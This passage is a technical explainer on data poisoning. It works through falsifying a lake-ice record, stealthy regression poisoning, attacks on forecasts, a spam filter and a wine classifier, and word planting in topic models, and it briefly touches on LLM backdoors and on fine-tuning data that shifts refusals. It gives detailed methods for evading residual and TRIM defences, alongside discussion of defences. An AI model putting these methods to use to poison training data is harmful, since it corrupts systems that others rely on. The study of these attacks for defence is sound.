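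The attacker may not need to flatten the trend completely. With a spread of 14 days, the standard error of the slope is a little under 0.05, so the trend is only about twice its standard error. Halving the slope would leave a trend that is hard to tell from chance. This would change the values for the end years by 2.5 days and take a quarter of the squared effort needed for a flat line.

A longer record takes more effort to falsify. With 201 yearly counts and the same slope, an attacker would have to change the counts for the first and last years by 10 days each under squared effort, or the count for a single year by about 677 days under absolute effort. The minimum effort depends on the size of the trend and how widely the years are spread, not on how noisy the counts are.

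An attacker who was allowed to delete data could use a very different attack and simply end the record after the winter of 1979–80. A line fitted to the 80 winters from 1900–01 up to then in Knox's table rises by about 0.06 days a year. Knox describes nearly steady conditions from about 1890 until 1979, followed by a slow decline. That decline is harder to hide now. The State Climatology Office gives a five-year running average of 74 days, and University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reports that average ice cover on Madison's lakes has shortened by a month or more since records began.

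### What a defender can see

Analysts often look for bad data in a regression by examining the residuals, the differences between the observed values and the fitted line. This works well against the single-year attack. Changing one of 101 counts by 172 days barely moves the line at that point, so that year's residual grows by about 165 days. Mei and Zhu therefore advise analysts facing this kind of attacker to check the extreme items first.

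The same attack is harder to spot in a very short record. In the five-year example, the falsified count is 7 days above the new line, while an unaltered count of 92 is 10 days below it. An end point pulls the line toward itself much more strongly when there are only four other points.

A defender can't detect the pivot attack from the residuals, however long the record is. The changes |b|uᵢ form a straight line, and least squares adds that whole line to its fit, so the residuals don't change. In the five-year example, they are 2, −4, 5, −6 and 3 both before and after the attack. The same is true with several features, because the best changes under squared effort are always a weighted sum of the feature columns. A defender would need information from outside the data set, such as the counts for neighbouring Lake Monona, which Knox prints in the same report.

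Automatic defences also tend to rely on residuals. TRIM, which Jagielski and colleagues introduced in *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018), repeatedly fits a model and keeps the points with the smallest errors for the next fit. It would discard a point with a 172-day change. But an attacker who expects such a filter can use more points and make each less extreme.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, turned this idea into an optimization problem. Their attacker controls the features and labels of a share of the training points and knows the clean data and the model, but not the defence. The attacker solves

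maximize αL − (1 − α)R over the poison points, subject to the learner training on clean and poison points together

L is the poisoned model's error on clean validation data, and R is the risk of detection. At α = 1 the attacker cares only about damage, and lower values put more weight on stealth. This is a bilevel problem like Mei and Zhu's, except that R replaces their measure of effort with a measure of how suspicious the poison looks.

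To define R, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues take two copies of the clean model, one shifted up and the other down by σ, the typical size of the clean residuals. They compute the poison points' mean squared error against each copy and multiply the two results. The product is zero if all the poison points lie on one of the copies, so an attacker trying to avoid detection places them about σ from the clean model, where clean points are also common. Points on the clean model itself would be even harder to detect, but they would do no damage. The researchers also had to rescale L and R. Without rescaling, the poison in a toy example jumped from obvious outliers at α = 1 to points among the clean data at α = 0.6.

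Whether an attacker should prefer many small changes to a few large ones again depends on what takes effort. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider training data from sensors. Devices from the same supplier often share a vulnerability, so an attacker who can compromise one can compromise many others with little extra effort. The number of altered points would then be a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

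They tested attacks with up to 45% poison on four data sets, covering loan interest rates, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of appliances. Besides TRIM, they first tried the Huber method, which limits the influence of large errors, and SEVER, which looks for points with unusual gradients. Stealthier attacks did less damage to an unprotected model, but the defences worked poorly against them. At α = 0.1, predictions were worse with most defences than with no defence. Even at α = 1, some defences helped only when poison made up less than about 15% of the data.

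The test settings may explain part of this failure. Because the experiments went up to 45% poison, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set the defences that need a rejection rate to discard 40% of the points, even when there was much less poison. Discarding that much clean data can do harm even without an attack.

That can't explain everything, though. In an artificial example, TRIM had the exact number of poison points and still missed some once they made up more than about 24% of the data. So much poison probably pulls the fitted line toward itself until the clean points have the larger errors, and TRIM discards those instead.

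Their own defence, BayesClean, fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives both a single number and a range of plausible values for each prediction. Poison that disagrees with the clean data widens this range, and BayesClean rejects points that lie too far from the prediction relative to the width of the range. The defender doesn't have to guess the share of poison. In the artificial example, BayesClean still filtered out the poison at 30%. On the real data sets, it did better than most other defences once the poison exceeded roughly 20–30%, and was competitive with them at lower shares when the attack was undisguised. DUTI, which relies on a small set of trusted examples, also did well except on the Boston data.

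The researchers repeated the tests on the loan and heart-disease data with small neural networks, and most defences again did poorly against stealthy attacks. On the loan data, the defences did worse overall than they had with linear regression.

### Forecasts from falsified histories

An autoregressive model predicts the next value in a series as a weighted sum of the most recent ones, and feeds its predictions back in to forecast further ahead. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models* (Alfeld, Zhu and Barford, 2016) studies an attacker who falsifies past values to steer these forecasts. The attacker knows the model's weights, and the forecaster keeps them fixed rather than refitting them to the falsified data. In NIST's terms, this is closer to evasion than to poisoning, despite the paper's title. The mathematics is still much the same as in the lake attack, because the forecasts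 are linear in the values the attacker changes.

In the running example, the forecast for a day is 0.5 times the previous day's value minus 0.6 times the value of the day before that. If Monday's value is 1 and Tuesday's is 2, the forecasts for Wednesday to Friday are 0.4, −1 and −0.74. Suppose the attacker wants Wednesday's forecast to be 1. If effort is measured as the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack lowers Monday's value by 1 and leaves Tuesday's alone. If it is measured as the sum of the squared changes, the best attack lowers Monday's value by 0.59 and raises Tuesday's by 0.49.

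An attacker cannot achieve some targets, however much they change the data. Forecasts of 1, 10 and 10 are impossible, because this model always follows 1 and 10 with 4.4. Limits on the changes rule out other targets. In a test on US natural gas prices from 2014, Alfeld and colleagues let the attacker raise past values by a total of 0.1 but not lower them. An attacker who wanted the ten-day forecast to spike on the fifth and tenth days succeeded almost completely. One who wanted dips on those days produced the second but largely missed the first, which would have been achievable without the limits.

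This attacker sees all the past values before changing any of them. *Optimal Attack Against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2020) considers an attacker who intervenes as the series unfolds. It treats the attack as a control problem, like steering a vehicle along a chosen path with as little fuel as possible.

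## Changing what a spam filter and a wine classifier rely on

In the lake attack, the fitted slope is a weighted sum of the yearly counts, so a short formula gives the smallest falsification that works. The weights of a logistic regression or a support vector machine (SVM) have no such formula, so the learner finds them by numerical search. The attacker has to work out how editing the data would change the result of that search, which Mei and Zhu did with the implicit gradient. They tested the method by trying to make a spam filter ignore the word "credit" and a wine classifier judge quality mainly by alcohol content.

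### How the trained weights follow the data

In both cases the attacker may change the features of every training example, but can't change labels or add examples. The goal is a set of target weights w⋆. With X for the table of features and X₀ for its clean version, the attacker's problem is to

minimize ½‖w − w⋆‖² + (ρ/2)‖X − X₀‖² over X, where w holds the weights that the learner returns for X

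Effort is thus a sum of squared changes, as in the pivot attack on the lake record.

The learner's optimality condition turns this into a single-level problem. Let F(X, w) be the slope of the learner's objective with respect to the weights, so that training returns the w at which F(X, w) = 0. If the attacker changes the data by a small amount dX, retraining moves the weights by some dw, to a place where the slope is zero again. To first order,

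(∂F/∂w) dw + (∂F/∂X) dX = 0

and therefore

dw/dX = −(∂F/∂w)⁻¹ (∂F/∂X)

This is the implicit gradient. ∂F/∂X measures how much the edit changes the slope of the learner's objective at the current weights. ∂F/∂w is the Hessian, or curvature, of that objective, and it determines how far the weights must move to cancel that change. The greater the curvature, the less they move. The formula requires a smooth F and an invertible Hessian.

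The attack then repeats five steps:

1. Train the learner on the current data to get w.
2. Compute the implicit gradient and, from it, the slope of the attacker's objective with respect to every feature value. By the chain rule, this slope is (dw/dX)ᵀ(w − w⋆) + ρ(X − X₀).
3. Subtract a small multiple of this slope from the data.
4. Project the result onto the allowed set, which means replacing any forbidden value by the nearest permitted one.
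5. Retrain and start again, with smaller steps as the search goes on.

In the printed paper, step 3 has a plus sign, which would make the attacker's objective worse. In both experiments, Mei and Zhu allowed the features to take any real value, so the projection had no effect.

Computing the implicit gradient for each step of the attack takes one training run and solving 57 linear equations. The spam data contain 4,601 emails with 57 features each, and the attacker could change any of these values. Nudging each value in turn and retraining would take 262,257 training runs for a single step.

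### The formulas for logistic regression

As before, let gᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(yᵢ xᵢ·w)) be the strength of an example's push. Without a bias term, the curvature and the implicit gradient are

H = Σ gᵢ(1 − gᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ + λI

∂w/∂xᵢ = H⁻¹ [gᵢyᵢ I − gᵢ(1 − gᵢ) xᵢwᵀ]

where I is the identity matrix and xᵢxᵢᵀ is the table of all products of two features of example i. (The λ in H belongs to the learner. Mei and Zhu call it μ, but their printed formula has the symbol for the attacker's weight in its place.) H always has an inverse when λ is above zero.

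Moving an example further in the direction of its label lengthens its push (the first term in the bracket) but weakens it (the second term), as it did in the teaching sets.

The attacker doesn't need the whole table of derivatives. It is enough to solve Hv = w − w⋆ once for the vector v. The slope of the attacker's objective for example i is then

gᵢyᵢ v − gᵢ(1 − gᵢ)(xᵢ·v) w + ρ(xᵢ − xᵢ⁰)

where xᵢ⁰ is the example's clean version.

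In a small example with one feature and λ = 1, the training set is x = 1 with label +1 and x = −1 with label −1. The optimality condition w = 2/(1 + eʷ) gives w ≈ 0.675. Both examples have g ≈ 0.337, and the curvature is 1 + 2 × 0.337 × 0.663 ≈ 1.447. For the positive example, the bracket is 0.3374 − 0.1509 = 0.1865, so the weight rises by 0.1865/1.447 ≈ 0.13 per unit increase in that example's feature.

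Suppose the attacker wants a weight of zero, can move only the positive example, and ignores effort for now. The slope of the risk is 0.675 × 0.129 ≈ 0.087, so a step of size 1 moves the example from 1 to 0.913. Retraining gives a weight of 0.663, close to the 0.664 predicted from the gradient. After many such steps, the example reaches −1, where it coincides with the negative example and the two cancel.

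The rate of 0.13 holds only near the starting point. Over a wider range, the weight rises and then falls again:

| Position of the positive example | −1 | 0 | 0.26 | 1 | 1.78 | 3 | 8.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained weight | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.675 | 0.717 | 0.68 | 0.50 |

The weight peaks when the example's margin is 1.28, the same margin as the most useful example in Liu and Zhu's teaching sets. An attacker who can move only this example cannot raise the weight above 0.717.

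The hump can also send the search to a worse solution. Suppose the clean example sits at 3 and the attacker wants a weight of 0.5. Two positions give that weight, 0.26 and 8.44. The first is nearer, but at 3 the weight falls as the example moves outward, so with a small ρ the search moves toward 8.44. The resulting attack takes almost four times the squared effort of the best one, and the attacker can't tell this from the gradient. Although the learner's problem is convex here, the attacker's isn't, because the trained weight is a curved function of the data.

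### A filter that ignores "credit"

The emails came from Spambase, a public data set in which each feature is the percentage of an email made up of one word or character. Mei and Zhu trained a logistic regression on it with a regularization strength chosen by cross-validation, equivalent to λ = 100 here. They made the target weights by training on a copy of the data with the "credit" feature set to zero. A feature that is always zero gets no weight, and the other weights stayed close to those of the original filter.

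The copy is itself a successful attack and served as the baseline. With ρ = 0.01, the search reduced the attacker risk to zero with an effort of 232, compared with 390 for the baseline. The search lowered the "credit" feature in spam and raised it in legitimate mail until the word no longer separated the two.

The optimality condition explains why this is cheaper than deleting the word. The target model gives "credit" no weight, so editing that feature leaves every email's score under the target unchanged, and with it every gᵢ. The conditions for the other 56 features already hold, because the copy had the same values for them. Only one condition remains, where cᵢ is the "credit" value of email i:

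Σ gᵢyᵢcᵢ = 0

Deleting the word makes every term zero, although only the total has to be. Let S be the total for the clean data. The argument that gave the pivot attack on the lake record also gives the cheapest edit to this one feature:

δᵢ = −S gᵢyᵢ / Σ gⱼ²

For a word that points to spam, S is positive. Spam then loses some of the word and legitimate mail gains some, as happened in the experiment. The emails that are hardest for the target model to classify change the most. The sum of the squared changes is S²/Σ gⱼ², which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality never exceeds the baseline's Σ cⱼ². Mei and Zhu don't give this formula, but it follows from their condition. An attacker editing only one feature could use it instead of the search, though editing other features too might reduce the sum a little more.

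Four emails are enough to compare the options. Here "credit" is the only feature, so the target model has no information and every g is ½.

| | Spam 1 | Spam 2 | Legitimate 1 | Legitimate 2 | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Word deleted everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Cheapest edit | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cheapest edit without negative values | 1.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

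All three edits give "credit" a weight of zero. The smallest edit is impossible with real mail, because the word would have to make up minus half a percent of an email. A real attacker would need the edit in the last row, which is where the projection step would start to matter. The attacker would also have to edit legitimate messages that other people wrote.

The comparison with the baseline is less impressive than it looks. Deleting the word is an obvious but wasteful attack, and any method that used the fact that only the total matters would beat it. Mei and Zhu define effort as proportional to the squared changes, so a drop from 390 to 232 means the changes are about 23% smaller.

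The risk of zero can't be exact either, if the search found a minimum. At w = w⋆ the slope of the risk is zero, but the effort term still pulls the data toward their clean values, so the minimum lies slightly short of the target. In the two-example case, an attacker with ρ = 0.01 who may move both points stops at a weight of about 0.02. The gap hardly matters in practice, but it means the final ratio of risk to effort depends on ρ, which the attacker chooses.

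### What changes at the margin of an SVM

For the SVM, the optimality condition has the same form, λw = Σ gᵢyᵢxᵢ, together with Σ gᵢyᵢ = 0 for the bias term. With the hinge loss, g is again 1 for a point inside the margin (y times its score is below 1), 0 for a point beyond it, and any value from 0 to 1 for a point exactly on it. Points beyond the margin drop out of the sum, so the model depends only on the points on or inside it, called support vectors, and an attacker gains nothing by moving the others slightly.

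Mei and Zhu differentiated this condition as though each g were a constant. Their implicit gradient is

∂w/∂xᵢ = (gᵢyᵢ/λ) I for a point on or inside the margin, and 0 for any other point

This formula is much simpler than the one for logistic regression because it doesn't require inverting a curvature matrix. But the values of g are constant only while no point lies on the margin. An example with two points and one feature shows what goes wrong when a point does lie there.

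Let one point be positive and the other negative, a distance d apart, with λ = 1. If d is below about 1.41, both points lie inside the margin and contribute fully to the weight, so w = d. If d is larger, both lie exactly on the margin, where their scores are +1 and −1, so w = 2/d. Moving the points apart therefore raises the weight until d reaches about 1.41, then lowers it.

At d = 1, the formula correctly predicts that the weight rises by 1 per unit when the positive point moves away from the negative one. At d = 2, g is ½ and the formula predicts a rise of ½ per unit, but the weight falls by ½ per unit. For points on the margin in this example, the formula always gives the correct magnitude of the change but the wrong sign.

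In a large data set with overlapping classes, few points lie exactly on the margin, normally at most 12 with 11 features and a bias term. Those few can still have a large effect, because their values of g readjust whenever another support vector moves. If there are 12, they alone fix the 11 weights and the bias, and a small change to any other wine has no effect until some point crosses the margin. The SVM formula is therefore best understood as a sensible direction for each step, which retraining then corrects.

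The gradient jumps when a point crosses the margin. A point moving outward loses its influence on the boundary while it is on the margin, and its gradient is zero once it is past. The search then won't move the point back, even if that would help, unless changes elsewhere shift the boundary enough to bring the point back inside the margin.

Mei and Zhu also write that the SVM attack is convex in this setting, and they refer to a longer technical report for the proof. If the claim held for the whole problem, the search could not stop at a poor attack. It does hold while every g stays fixed, because the weights are then a linear function of the features and both parts of the attacker's objective are sums of squares.

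Convexity fails when the values of g change. In the example above, the trained weight equals the target of 1 at d = 1 and d = 2, but it is 1.33 at the midpoint, d = 1.5. A convex function can't be higher at a midpoint than the average of its values at the two ends. With λ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the settings of the wine experiment, the attacker's objective at the midpoint is about 0.05 above that average, wherever the clean points are. An SVM attacker can therefore get stuck too.

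### Making alcohol the mark of a good wine

The wine data set has 1,600 wines, each with 11 measured features and a quality score. Mei and Zhu rescaled each feature to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and split the scores into two classes at 5. To construct the target weights w⋆, they replaced the quality labels with labels showing only whether a wine's alcohol content was above average, then trained an SVM on them. The resulting weight on alcohol was far larger than the weight on any other feature.

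The attacker had to reach these weights while keeping the true quality labels. The baseline, called the naive attack, moved each wine separately to the nearest position where the target model would classify it correctly with a full margin. This attack needed an effort of 515 to bring the risk to zero, while the search needed 370. Most of the change was to the alcohol feature, which rose sharply in the good wines.

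The naive attack is wasteful for the same reason as deleting "credit". It changes every wine that disagrees with the target, but the optimality condition restricts only the sum of the pushes, so a wine can stay on the wrong side if others compensate for it. The machine-teaching attack's changes are about 15% smaller. Neither experiment includes a lower bound of the kind that Suya and colleagues later computed, so we don't know how much smaller the changes could be.

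The attack on the spam filter can go unnoticed because ignoring one word, out of 57 features, barely changes the filter. A classifier that sorts wines by alcohol disagrees with the original about many wines, so its accuracy should fall when it is tested on clean data. Both attacks also leave traces in the edited feature. Mei and Zhu expect analysts to notice legitimate emails full of the word "credit" once they know where to look.

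### One poison point at a time

Gradient attacks on the SVM had appeared three years earlier. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov let the attacker add a single point to the training data. The attacker drew a separate validation set and looked for the position for the new point that would maximize the trained SVM's hinge loss on that set. The attack had no target model and no penalty on the attacker's effort.

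Their search starts from a copy of a real example with its label flipped. At each step they retrain the SVM, compute how a small move of the poison point would change the validation loss, and move the point in a direction that increases that loss. To compute this change, they sort the training points into those on the margin, those inside it and those beyond it. They then differentiate the conditions for the points on the margin, a step missing from Mei and Zhu's formula, so that the bias and the values of g can readjust.

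The result is exact only while no point moves from one set to another. Biggio and colleagues couldn't easily tell how large a step would leave the sets unchanged, so they used many small steps of fixed size. The search stops if the poison point itself moves beyond the margin. With a linear SVM, the damage can grow without limit as the point moves outward, so they also had to confine the point to a box.

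They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 against 1, with 100 training images. In the runs they show, one poison point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The poisoned images came to look more like the digit they were labeled as. For example, the lower part of a 7 straightened until it resembled a 1.

To add more points, Biggio and colleagues placed them one at a time, choosing the best available position for each given those already placed. This greedy approach can miss pairs of points that work well together but poorly alone. Mei and Zhu's method moves all the data at once, so it can coordinate the changes, as it did when it balanced small edits in thousands of emails against each other. However, Biggio and colleagues claimed only to find good local maxima. In a small two-dimensional example, they plotted the error for every position of the added point and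 found several peaks.

### Does the search find the best attack?

The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) credits Mei and Zhu with proving that the bilevel approach gives optimal attacks on simple models. For a convex learner, the best solution of their single-level problem is an optimal attack, but the gradient search may return a different solution, as both small examples above illustrate. Running the search from several starting points would be an obvious precaution.

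It is hard to know how much such searches miss on real data, because nobody has the true optimum to compare with. *The Hammer and the Nut* (Cinà, Biggio and colleagues, 2021) offers one indication. It examines whether an attacker needs bilevel optimization to poison linear classifiers. The attacker tries to raise the test error by adding points with false labels. The method places each point where examples of one class are most densely packed and labels it as another class. It needs a separate sample of similar data but no access to the training set or the model's parameters, and it never retrains the learner.

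The heuristic chooses different positions from the bilevel attack. In a two-dimensional illustration, the best position under the exact objective is in a far corner of the plane, while the heuristic picks the middle of a class. Even so, the heuristic did about as much damage to SVMs and logistic regression as gradient-based bilevel attacks did on pairs of digits from MNIST and pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, and more when regularization was weak.

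If a method that ignores the learner can beat a search designed around it, the search has probably stopped well short of the best attack. Part of the difference might come from testing on new data, since the bilevel attack optimizes for the validation data. The finding doesn't carry over directly to the spam and wine attacks. Many different data sets can raise a model's error, but these attacks aim for chosen weights, which means satisfying one equation per weight, and knowing where the data is dense doesn't help with that. Still, the finding weakens the case for complicated optimization when an attacker only wants a bad model.

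### Without convexity

Most of what the method relies on no longer holds for a deep network. Zero slope doesn't identify the trained model, and Kreer, Wu and colleagues, in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, point out that the curvature matrix of a large model is singular, so it has no inverse. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *Infusion*, used the implicit gradient anyway, with an approximate curvature matrix and a small constant added to its diagonal, as λ is in H. They edited 100 of 45,000 training images and retrained a small image classifier for one last pass through the data. The probability of the class they wanted rose in all 2,000 trials, and the share of trials in which the model chose that class went from 10% to 37%, though the effect shrank with longer retraining. In a language model with 8 million parameters, edits meant to swap one animal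 word for another changed which word ranked higher at only about 0.1% of positions. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used the implicit gradient to rank fine-tuning examples by their expected effect on how often the model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Removing the top examples or counting them double didn't reliably have the predicted effect. Rewriting the responses in those examples did change the behaviour, and by more than rewriting responses in random examples, so the gradient was still useful for choosing which examples to rewrite.

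In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) dropped the optimality condition and differentiated through each update of the training run. This gives an exact gradient without assuming that training reached a minimum. With standard training routines, the gradient was often infinite and of little use, because tiny changes in the data had erratic effects on the final model. They therefore made training smoother, for instance by scaling down the network's last layer. Altering 2.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images then cut the model's accuracy from 92% to 78%. The gradient-cancelling attack of Lu and colleagues lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point under the same limits. A real attacker can't choose the victim's training routine, so Engstrom and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on the same poisoned images, and its accuracy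 fell from 92.8% to 82.6%.

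## Planting words in a topic model

Topic models are harder to attack than the spam filter and the wine classifier because they learn from unlabelled documents and their training has no single correct result for given data. A topic model takes a collection of documents, called a corpus, and returns lists of words that tend to occur together. In *The Security of Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, Mei and Zhu (2015) asked how an attacker can change the corpus as little as possible so that an analyst sees the topics the attacker has chosen. They note that such attacks become attractive when topics influence decisions, especially about money. Other attacks target a finished topic model and leave the training corpus unchanged. One example, by Eisenhofer, Quiring and colleagues in *No more Reviewer #2*, targets systems that assign papers to reviewers.

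### What the learner does with a corpus

Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in 2003, treats a topic as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and a document as a mixture of topics. Under LDA, each word in a document comes from two random draws, first a topic from the document's mixture and then a word from that topic. The learner is given only the words and must infer the topics and mixtures from them.

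LDA produces topics without names, so analysts name each one after reading its most probable words. In *Causal Effect of Group Diversity on Redundancy and Coverage in Peer-Reviewing* (2024), for example, the top three words of one topic found in reviewers' abstracts were "agent", "policy" and "learning", and the researchers called it reinforcement learning. An attacker who gets one word into a topic's top ten words can therefore change what an analyst thinks the topic is about.

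Computing the exact probabilities of all possible topics and mixtures is infeasible. Variational inference replaces them with a simpler distribution and adjusts it to be as close as possible to the exact one. Let n_dv be the number of times word v occurs in document d, and let s_dvk be the share of those occurrences that the learner attributes to topic k. In a common version of the algorithm, the solution satisfies three sets of equations:

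c_kv = b + Σ_d n_dv s_dvk

h_dk = a + Σ_v n_dv s_dvk

s_dvk is proportional to exp(ψ(h_dk)) × exp(ψ(c_kv)) / exp(ψ(C_k))

Here c_kv is the expected count of word v in topic k, C_k is the sum of these counts over all words, and h_dk is the expected number of words in document d that belong to topic k. The constants a and b are usually small, and ψ is the digamma function. Unless the count x is small, exp(ψ(x)) is close to x − ½, so the third equation gives a word a large share for a topic if the topic takes up much of the document and the word is already common in the topic. The learned probability of word v in topic k is p_kv = c_kv / C_k.

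These equations serve the same purpose as the optimality condition for the linear learners, but satisfying them guarantees less. Variational inference for LDA is not convex, and the equations hold at every local optimum. Each solution with ten distinct topics has more than 3.6 million equivalent versions that differ only in how the topics are numbered, and there may also be solutions with different topics. An attacker who satisfies the equations has shown that the desired topics are one possible result of training, but an analyst who starts the algorithm from other random values may get a different result.

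Some learners avoid this difficulty. *An end-to-end Differentially Private Latent Dirichlet Allocation* describes one such learner, a spectral method that solves a moment-matching equation by tensor decomposition instead of searching for an optimum. Mei and Zhu attacked the variational learner.

### The attack step by step

With squared distance as the risk, as in the earlier cases, the attacker's problem is to

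minimize ½ Σ (p_kv − p⋆_kv)² over the word counts n, subject to p being the result of variational inference on n

The target p⋆ can be the clean topics with the probability of one word raised or lowered. Two budgets replace the effort term. One limits the number of changes in the whole corpus, and the other limits the number in each document so that none looks strange. No count may fall below zero.

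Word counts are whole numbers, so the search cannot adjust them in small steps. Mei and Zhu therefore let the counts take any real value during the search and rounded them at the end. A document may temporarily contain 0.3 of a word, but the equations above work for fractions too.

Computing the implicit gradient requires the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every topic probability with respect to every word count. The spam filter had 57 weights, whereas a modest corpus with 2,000 documents, 5,000 different words and ten topics has 50,000 topic probabilities and ten million word counts, so its Jacobian contains 500 billion derivatives. Computing them exactly would also require solving for the response of every share s_dvk. Mei and Zhu replaced the exact Jacobian with a simple approximation.

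The equations suggest what such an approximation can look like. If the shares stay fixed, one more occurrence of word v in document d raises c_kv by s_dvk and leaves the other expected counts in topic k alone. With e_kv = p_kv − p⋆_kv for the current error, the slope of the attacker's risk for that word count is then

Σ_k (s_dvk / C_k) × (e_kv − Σ_w e_kw p_kw)

The learner has already computed every quantity in this formula. If a word's probability under a topic is too low, e_kv is negative and adding the word usually lowers the risk, most of all in documents where the learner would attribute the word to that topic.

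The search then uses the same loop as the attacks on the linear classifiers, except that variational inference trains the model and an approximate gradient replaces the exact one. The projection step brings the word counts back within the two budgets and sets negative counts to zero. The last step rounds the counts.

Mei and Zhu describe the result as optimal only "up to local optima". The attacker's search can get stuck at a local optimum, as it could with the linear classifiers, and with the topic model the learner's search can too.

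### Why the choice of documents matters

A small example compares the effects of planting the same few words in different documents. The numbers are calculated from the equations and are not a published result. Suppose a corpus has two equally large topics, war and budget. Half of the documents are 80% war and 20% budget, and the other half are the reverse. Some word occurs 100 times in each half, so the learner attributes 100 of its 200 occurrences to each topic. The documents are long, so a few changes don't alter their mixtures.

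| Change to the word's occurrences | Change in its war count if shares stay fixed | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Add 10 in war documents | +8 | +13.3 |
| Add 5 in each kind of document | +5 | +5 |
| Add 10 in budget documents | +2 | −3.3 |
| Delete 10 in war documents | −8 | −13.3 |

Adding ten copies of a word to war documents raises the word's expected count in the war topic by more than ten. The copies directly add 8, and because they make the word more typical of war, the learner also reassigns some existing occurrences to that topic. Scattering the copies evenly across documents reduces the direct gain to 5 and eliminates the gain from reassignment.

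Random insertion becomes more wasteful as the number of topics grows. If there are ten equally common topics and the attacker inserts a new word at random, only about a tenth of the insertions land in the target topic. The attacker then needs roughly ten times as many insertions as with well-chosen documents, and the word would appear in all ten topics.

The table also shows that fixed shares can get the direction of a change wrong. They predict that additions to budget documents will slightly raise the war count, but retraining lowers it. This error will rarely affect an attacker who can make only a few changes, because the predicted gain is largest in the war documents and the changes go there first. However, the retraining result means that an attacker who can only add words could still push a word out of a topic by planting it in documents about something else, although deleting it from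 war documents is four times as effective in this example.

### "Marijuana" in Congress

Mei and Zhu's budgets ranged from 0.06% to 0.55% of the corpus. In one corpus, made up of transcripts of US congressional debates, adding "marijuana" about 350 times across 320 documents brought the word into the top ten of a topic. That is barely more than one addition per altered document, so someone reading a single speech would have little reason to suspect anything.

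Another attack removed "Iraq" from the top words of a topic about war. The clean documents counteract this attack because every use of the word in a speech about the war supports its place in the topic. They counteracted the attack on "marijuana" less, since a word that speakers rarely use has few occurrences tying it to other topics. Similarly, data that don't contain a backdoor trigger do little to counteract it.

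To get a planted word into a topic's top ten, the attacker has to make it more frequent in that topic than the word currently in tenth place. Suppose a corpus has a million words and ten equal topics, and the tenth word of the chosen topic makes up 1% of that topic, for an expected count of 1,000. If nearly all copies of the planted word are assigned to the topic, the attacker needs slightly more than 1,000 of them, or about 0.1% of the corpus. With 100 equal topics, and the tenth word still at 1%, a little over 100 copies would be enough, so an analyst who chooses finer topics reduces the number of copies needed to falsify each one.

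If a corpus is ten times as large but has the same topics, a topic's tenth-ranked word occurs ten times as often, so the attacker has to plant ten times as many words. Souly and colleagues, however, found that 250 documents were enough to backdoor language models, regardless of the amount of clean text. A backdoor only has to work when its trigger appears, so it doesn't have to outrank ordinary words whose counts grow with the corpus, as a planted word does.

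Adding isolated words can leave ungrammatical text. Mei and Zhu therefore also tried attacks that could only swap a word for another of the same part of speech, such as a noun for a noun, and attacks that had to work with whole sentences. A swap keeps the document's length and usually its grammar. A sentence reads naturally but brings along words that the attacker may not want, and these words affect the topics as well. Like any extra restriction, these rules can't lower the minimum number of changes. (The paper's text and its table name different corpora for the sentence attack, which makes that result hard to compare with the others.)

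### When the analyst uses another algorithm

These attacks assume that the attacker knows how the analyst fits the model. To test what happens when that assumption is wrong, Mei and Zhu built poisoned corpora against variational inference and then fitted LDA by Gibbs sampling, another standard method. The attacks worked almost as well.

Gibbs sampling repeatedly goes through the corpus and draws a new topic for each word. The probability of drawing topic k is proportional to the number of other words in the document that currently belong to k, times the frequency of the word in k, with small constants added. This is nearly the formula for the share s_dvk, which probably explains why the attack also worked on Gibbs sampling. This is a mild test of whether the attack transfers, though, since both algorithms fit the same model.

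Other choices, such as the number of topics, could matter more. If the analyst asks for 20 topics instead of 10, the attacker's target topic may split in two. The peer-review researchers chose their number of topics by optimizing a coherence score on the data, so an attacker would have to predict that choice as well. The attacker also has to know the corpus. Congressional speeches are public, and even a private corpus may not stay entirely secret. *Membership Inference Attacks and Privacy in Topic Modeling* (Manzonelli, Zhang and Vadhan, 2024) presents an attack that can confidently identify documents an LDA model was trained on.

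Many analysts now use different models altogether. *Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries* (2026) describes two newer kinds. BERTopic uses a language model to convert documents into vectors, then groups them into clusters. The other kind uses a large language model to generate topics directly from documents in its prompt. According to *Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis* (2026), it is still unsettled which family works best, because people like the large language models' output, but it is less stable and sometimes wrong.

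There seems to be no published poisoning attack on BERTopic or on prompted language models used for topic modeling. BERTopic looks vulnerable to planted words in much the same way, since it picks a cluster's keywords by how often they occur there compared with elsewhere, and one extra word will rarely move a long document to another cluster. A prompted language model doesn't train on the corpus, so an attacker has no training equation to differentiate.

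### Attacking a stand-in

An attacker who doesn't know the learner can train a substitute on similar data, design the poison to work against the substitute, and hope it also works against the real learner. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) tested this on classifiers in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. Their attacker knows which features the target classifier uses, but not its training data or algorithm, and wants to raise its error rate.

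They derived a simple rule for when an attack built on a substitute model should work on the victim. If the attacker moves a poison point a short, fixed distance in the direction that most damages the substitute, the damage to the victim is, to a first approximation, the best achievable damage times the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. An attacker whose gradients are 60 degrees apart does half the damage that full knowledge of the victim would allow, and at 90 degrees the attack has no effect.

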